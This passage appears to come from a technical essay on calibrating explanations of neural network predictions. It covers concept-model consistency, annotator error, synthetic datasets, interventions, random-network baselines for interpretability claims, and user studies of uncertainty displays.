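The probability of the reason and the probability of the label also have to be consistent. Suppose a model's only reason for "woodpecker" is a red head, and that 99% of birds with red heads and 1% of other birds are woodpeckers. If the head is red with a probability of 0.6, then

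P(woodpecker) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

A standard concept bottleneck model feeds the score of 0.6 directly into the label predictor instead of computing this average. A logistic predictor that outputs 0.99 for a score of 1 and 0.01 for a score of 0 will output 0.71 for a score of 0.6. The label probability is then 11 points too high, even if the concept score is perfectly calibrated. A stochastic concept model can get the right answer by drawing a 0 or 1 for the concept many times and averaging the resulting predictions.

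Being consistent does not mean being equal. If H is entropy,

H(label) ≤ H(reason) + H(label, given the reason)

A label can be more certain than its reason, as when two models predict "woodpecker" for different reasons. But if the reason is certain and determines the label, the label must be certain too. If a display shows "red head: 1.00" and "woodpecker: 0.60" alongside a rule that red heads always mean woodpeckers, at least one of the three must be wrong.

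Sokol and colleagues criticise methods that ignore the label's probability. Such methods cannot meet this condition, because they would explain "woodpecker" the same way at a probability of 0.51 as at 0.99. Consistency is the easiest of these checks to run, because a developer can test for it without knowing any true explanations. But passing it proves little, since two wrong probabilities can be consistent with each other.

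### Annotators and planted truths

Every other check needs a reference, a way to find out which statements are true. For concept presence, the obvious reference is a person who looks at the photograph. This works best for visible, clearly defined concepts, such as whether a bird's head is red. Having several people check each photograph can reduce the effect of careless mistakes.

Annotators' mistakes can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose the statements a model makes with 95% confidence are true 95% of the time, but the annotators are wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the model. The model and the annotators will agree in only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. If they instead make the same mistakes, for example because both guess the leg colour from the species, their agreement will overstate the model's accuracy.

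Collins and colleagues judged the CUB-S workers against species-level averages, which they stress were "not definitive ground truth". Some of the workers' apparent errors came from detail that the original annotations lacked, although a manual check also found real mistakes. If a branch hides the tail, even an expert may be unable to provide a reference answer. The developer could then change the target to "what a randomly chosen annotator would answer", which can be measured but describes annotators rather than the tail.

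Researchers can do without annotators by building datasets in which they set the ground truth themselves. In UMNIST, a synthetic dataset by Collins and colleagues, each image mixes handwritten digits, and the task is to add them up. The researchers know how uncertain the labels are because they control the uncertainty with a setting, δ. At 0, the digits are unmixed and the labels certain, and at 1, the concept labels are random. Datasets built this way are also the best reference for data support, because whoever writes the rule that generates the labels knows which features matter.

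Real data may behave differently from data with a planted rule. UMNIST applies the same δ to every concept, while real annotators are more certain about some concepts than others. A network also may not learn the rule planted in the data. If the researcher defines woodpeckers by their red heads but nearly all of them also have barred backs, the network may learn to use the backs. The explanation "This prediction rests on the barred back" would then describe the network correctly, but not the planted rule. To plant a rule in the model, the researcher has to build or alter the model itself.

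### Exact computations and interventions

Researchers can check estimates of numerical error against the model's own outputs, without human judgement. A photograph divided into 12 patches has only 2¹² = 4,096 versions with patches hidden, so a researcher can run the network on all of them, calculate the exact score, and see whether a 95% interval from 100 samples contains it.

An exact computation may still cover less than the reader wants to know. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for connections in a language model, but the scores changed from sentence to sentence, so no single score can confirm that a connection matters for the task as a whole. Exactness also doesn't help establish what the parts of a model mean, such as the named concepts in Steerling-8B.

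An intervention tests what would happen if something were different. If an explanation attributes "woodpecker" to the red head, a researcher can recolour the head, leave the rest of the photograph unchanged and see whether the label changes. Over many photographs, changes predicted with 80% probability should occur 80% of the time. Interventions are the best reference for what a model's output depends on, and they can also show what a concept detector responds to.

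To test whether a concept's name is accurate, the researcher has to alter the input, not the concept's value. Setting "striped wing" to zero inside a concept bottleneck model changes the label exactly as the weights imply, whatever the detector responds to. An edited photograph, however, may look unlike anything in the training set. Interventions on one model also cannot establish data support, because they do not show whether a different model would fit the data equally well.

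Even a well-placed intervention can mislead if the rest of the system adjusts, so a small effect does not prove that the removed part was doing little. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from brains and language models. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing immediately, while permanently damaging that region causes only a passing deficit. In language models, when researchers remove an attention head, a unit that moves information between words, later components can partly compensate, and the amount of compensation varies with the input.

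### The objection that no explanation is the right one

Calibration compares statements with facts, and a critic can object that no fact determines which explanation of a prediction is right. Two circuits that share almost no connections can reproduce a language model's behaviour equally well, and a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer may need different accounts of the same decision. If several explanations are equally good, an 80% probability that one of them is "the explanation" can't be calibrated, because there is no correct answer to check it against.

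*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts the premise that a neural network has no single correct explanation, but not the conclusion. It asks researchers to specify three things: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The questions can include interventions, such as what the network would output if a certain unit had the value 1. Each explanation e then has an expected error:

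L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

People are free to choose the questions, but once they have chosen, the network determines which explanation has the lowest error.

The paper tests this idea on a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The possible explanations are four circuits: A alone, B alone, both units, or neither. In each circuit, the units left out are fixed at 0. If a circuit only has to match the network's output for each input, A alone, B alone and both together all match perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because A and B play identical roles and any rule that treats them alike leaves them tied.

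Questions about interventions break the tie. When a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only B ignores the change and wrongly predicts 0 when X is 0. Suppose both inputs are equally common, half of the questions are about ordinary outputs, a quarter set A to 1 and a quarter set B to 1. The expected errors are then

| Circuit | Expected error |
|---|---|
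| A and B | 0 |
| A alone | ¼ × ½ = 0.125 |
| B alone | ¼ × ½ = 0.125 |
| Neither | ½ × ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 0.75 |

The same puzzle can arise in brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice preparing a movement, which both halves of the brain help to plan. When researchers briefly silenced the motor area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Both results were needed to show that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

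So the reply works where someone knows which interventions to try. The right ones are obvious in the tiny network, but in a large one, backup pathways may operate only for some inputs, and the paper calls the search for the right interventions an open problem. It also concedes that two incompatible explanations can get equally high scores on interventions. Researchers can even choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. As a safeguard, the paper requires them to report their choice, which lets readers discount the result but does not correct it.

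Where a tie remains, it is better to change the statement than to divide the probability. Giving "A is the circuit" a probability of ½ would be meaningless, because no further fact about the network could make it true or false. Calibration is well defined for statements such as "A alone is enough to produce the output", which is true, and "removing A changes the output", which is false. The objection therefore applies to probabilities for "the explanation" but not to probabilities for what an explanation predicts. The drawback is that a user who wanted one reason gets several narrower facts. Some explanations, such as "this head looks like that head", also predict nothing until someone adds a further statement, such as "covering the head would change the label".

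### Explanations as statistical estimates

On this view, an explanation is an estimate from limited evidence, so it needs error bars and a comparison with chance, as other estimates do. The salmon in the paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake is easy to make with concept models. A linear layer from 112 concepts to 200 species has 22,400 weights, and testing each one at the 5% level would flag about 1,120 of them even if none mattered.

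The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on networks that cannot contain what the researcher is looking for, such as copies with random weights. If T is the explanation's score on the real network, then

p-value = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, predicted much better than chance whether film reviews were positive, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the latitude and longitude of places, tested in a small model called Pythia, the final layers clearly beat the random baseline,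 so the test can confirm a finding as well as reject one. The layers that failed on parts of speech may still contain that information without having computed it, because much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word and survives a pass through random layers.

Prototype networks could use a similar baseline: the same network with random prototypes. PINet's stability score of about 75% would be impressive if that baseline scored 20%, but not if it scored 70%.

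Neither a small p-value nor a narrow error bar gives a calibrated probability that an explanation is right. A p-value of 0.01 means that random networks seldom do as well, not that the explanation has a 99% chance of being right. Error bars describe how much an estimate varies between samples, seeds or settings, but they don't show whether even the best permitted explanation fits badly, whether a different one fits equally well, or whether the researcher measured the wrong thing, such as information the network contains but never uses. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends that researchers also report the remaining error of their best explanation, and all the tied explanations when the evidence cannot separate them.

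Hu and colleagues take a related position but put more weight on interventions that distinguish between rival accounts than on statistical tests. They want researchers to treat even the choice of explanatory unit, whether single neurons, circuits or patterns across many units, as a hypothesis. Both kinds of evidence seem necessary, because doing better than a random network does not rule out a rival explanation, and the result of an intervention on ten photographs may not generalise.

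### People who see uncertain explanations

Calibrated probabilities are useful only if people act on them sensibly, and there is little evidence about whether they do. The most direct evidence comes from *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), in which people accepted or rejected wines with the help of a computer's quality score. A bar chart explained the score by dividing it among five chemical measurements, such as alcohol and acidity. Some measurements were imprecise, so their contributions to the score were uncertain. One version of the chart showed this uncertainty. Another, called Suppress, reduced the contributions of imprecise measurements and gave more weight to the others, and a third did both.

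The analysis covered 131 online participants. Each used two of five systems, including one with no explanation, and judged 15 borderline wines with each. Displaying the uncertainty increased the time people took per wine to 18.3 seconds, from 15.3 with the ordinary chart. It did not significantly change their trust, confidence or number of correct decisions, which was 12.0 out of 15 compared with 12.6. With Suppress, people made about 13.9 correct decisions and trusted the system more, but their own estimates of wine quality were not significantly closer to the truth than with the ordinary chart.

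This is evidence against assuming that error bars help, but it does not show that they are useless. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose wines on which the system performed well, so participants had little reason to distrust it. Calibrated uncertainty should help most when some explanations are wrong and people need to know which ones. The study also examined uncertain measurements, not uncertainty about which model the data support.

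Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such displays can be misread or misused. One participant thought the uncertainty of the individual contributions came on top of the uncertainty of the total score, when it was only a breakdown of it. Another believed that a low level of vinegar taint should improve a wine, but the chart gave it a contribution of −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She used that uncertainty to justify keeping her belief and raising her estimate by a full point. Others found the display helpful because it showed them where the uncertainty in the total came from.

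Slack and colleagues hid the parts of 15 handwritten digits that either LIME or BayesLIME rated most important, then asked 31 students and researchers to guess the digits. For BayesLIME, they used the explanation of each digit that their uncertainty measure rated most reliable. People found these digits harder to guess, so the hidden parts were probably more informative. This supports using uncertainty to select explanations, but the participants didn't see the uncertainty, so the study doesn't show what people would do with it.

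Language models seem to make better use of it. Chatterjee and colleagues gave three of them seven findings about a skin lesion, each predicted by a separate classifier, and asked whether the lesion was malignant. This input resembles the output of a concept bottleneck model. Adding the classifiers' confidence in each finding raised the models' macro-F1 by 0.25, 2.9 and 9.1 percentage points, although nobody had calibrated those confidences. The result shows that the confidences contain usable information, although a language model that uses them well is not a substitute for a doctor.

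*The effect of explainable AI and uncertainty quantification* (2025) reports that explanations and uncertainty estimates made AI systems more usable for 131 medical students in Singapore and China, but that the students also needed clinically relevant explanations and some context for the uncertainty. Doctors may need these too. The students' usability ratings do not show whether they could tell a good explanation from a bad one.

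Measuring that ability requires care because users' confidence in their own abilities can distort results based on how often they agree with a model or switch to its answer. Papantonis and Belle (2023) give this warning in *Why not both?*, which studied explanations and uncertainty estimates together. A confident expert may ignore a good explanation and an unsure novice may accept a bad one, regardless of how the explanation is displayed. It is more informative to measure whether people's confidence rises and falls with their accuracy. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) measured this in a pre-registered experiment with 445 participants, but the uncertainty concerned predictions, not explanations.

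The same design would suit the 1,000 concept statements. One group of users would see 80% beside every statement, and another would see 95% beside the easy ones and 65% beside the hard ones. Both groups would have time to check half the statements. If the second group did not check more of the hard statements and catch more errors, the extra work of calibrating easy and hard statements separately would not have helped them.
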